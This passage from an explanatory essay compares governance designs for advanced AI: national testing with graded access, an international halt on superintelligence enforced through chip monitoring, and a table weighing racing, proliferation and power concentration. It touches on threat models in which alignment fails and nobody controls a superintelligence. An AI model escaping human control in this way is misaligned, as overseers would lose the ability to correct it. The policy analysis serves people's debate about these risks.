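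The length of the lead this rule allows depends on how quickly AI is improving. If effective compute grows ninefold each year, a tenfold gap is a lead of about a year. If automated research increased effective compute 100,000-fold in a year, the same gap would be a lead of about ten weeks. The rule would therefore hold the leader back most when a runaway lead is most likely, but it would also leave less time to test the weights before rivals received them. Each sale would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

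A stricter version would limit a single public project to pretraining and safety testing, and leave private companies to adapt and sell its models. That would prevent a race to train ever larger models and still give customers a choice of suppliers. But the project would have the most capable systems before anyone else and could try to use them itself, so outsiders would need to monitor how it used its computers.

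One commenter on Forethought's note argued that regulation this extensive amounts to centralization, because one authority decides who may train what and when. Davidson thinks the number of builders still matters for the concentration of power. A corrupt regulator would need the companies' help to misuse the strongest models. It could still favor a friendly company or suspend a critic, so it would need published standards and a court that could overrule it.

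National testing doesn't bind foreign developers, and badly chosen tests could waste safety researchers' time without preventing anything dangerous. This design is most useful to someone who expects danger to rise gradually and visibly, because regulators would then have time to improve the tests.

### An international halt

A halt would rule out both centralized and distributed development of superintelligence, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt.

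The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, one-thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft treaty. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴, so companies couldn't train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing models that are safe.

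Enforcement would start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips. Countries could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and eventually by disrupting the offending project themselves.

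The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now requires 10²⁴ operations would fall below the monitored range in a little over four years. They argue that the ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

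All this would give governments a great deal of authority. Officials would know where the chips are, decide which research is legal and track the people able to do it. Scher and colleagues accept that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but consider the present course worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

That reply fits awkwardly with their main argument. They expect developers to fail at alignment, and an AI that nobody controls can't make its owner a dictator. The halt would therefore prevent a dictatorship based on superintelligence only if alignment would otherwise have succeeded, which they consider unlikely, but it would create new police powers either way. The plan makes most sense to someone who thinks extinction is likely enough to justify those powers. As they suggest, narrow legal authority and multilateral control could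 make the powers less harmful.

The agreement must cover the whole world to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone might gain a couple of years. Because the plan leaves existing chips in place, a country that broke the agreement could resume training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose many of the benefits of today's AI.

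Once a dangerous model exists, a halt would require governments to restrict how people run it as well as training, including any copies people had already downloaded. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop early, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Davidson has tentatively said he would prefer an international pause in two years to one now, though he supports work that makes a pause more achievable. In favor of waiting, MacAskill argues that capable AI researchers could do much more safety work during a later pause.

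The agreement to halt development could end once alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. It could also end with a globally monitored project to build advanced AI. Development would then eventually be centralized, and governments would still have to decide who controlled the project.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the four designs on the dangers that have divided people over centralization, assuming that governments can put each design into practice.

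| Design | Mistaken unilateral action | Racing | Spread of dangerous capabilities | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International project | Low for major decisions, which need six of nine founders | Ends among members but could intensify with China | Low if security holds across many countries | Shared among governments unless the United States seizes the project |
| Open global investment | Depends on the number of companies and the host's rules | Somewhat weaker because rivals share the profits | Depends on the host's rules | Wide ownership, but founders or the host may keep control |
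| Common tests and graded access | Low where developers need approval | Weaker at home but largely unchanged abroad | Lower for models that fail the tests, though selling weights adds risk | Several builders but one powerful regulator |
| International halt | Very low while enforcement works | Stops except for secret projects | Slows sharply, but released models remain | Nobody owns a superintelligence, but enforcers gain broad powers |

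How quickly an arrangement can be set up also matters. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* guesses that open investment would take months and an international project years. Intelsat's history supports the estimate of years. Negotiations for its temporary agreements lasted from 1962 to 1964, and the permanent agreements took from 1969 to 1973. Forethought has suggested that the United States pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses agreed thresholds, and use the month to draft treaties with other countries. A month seems far too short unless diplomats have settled most of the text beforehand.

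Governments could begin with the designs that are quicker to set up and add others later. Bostrom thinks an AGI company could start under ordinary corporate law and gain the protection of a treaty later. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building, then move toward a full halt as political support grew. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that even a single national project develop ways to verify international limits on AI. Any of these treaties would benefit from reliable ways to check what chips are doing, and governments can fund research on them before agreeing on how many projects there should be.
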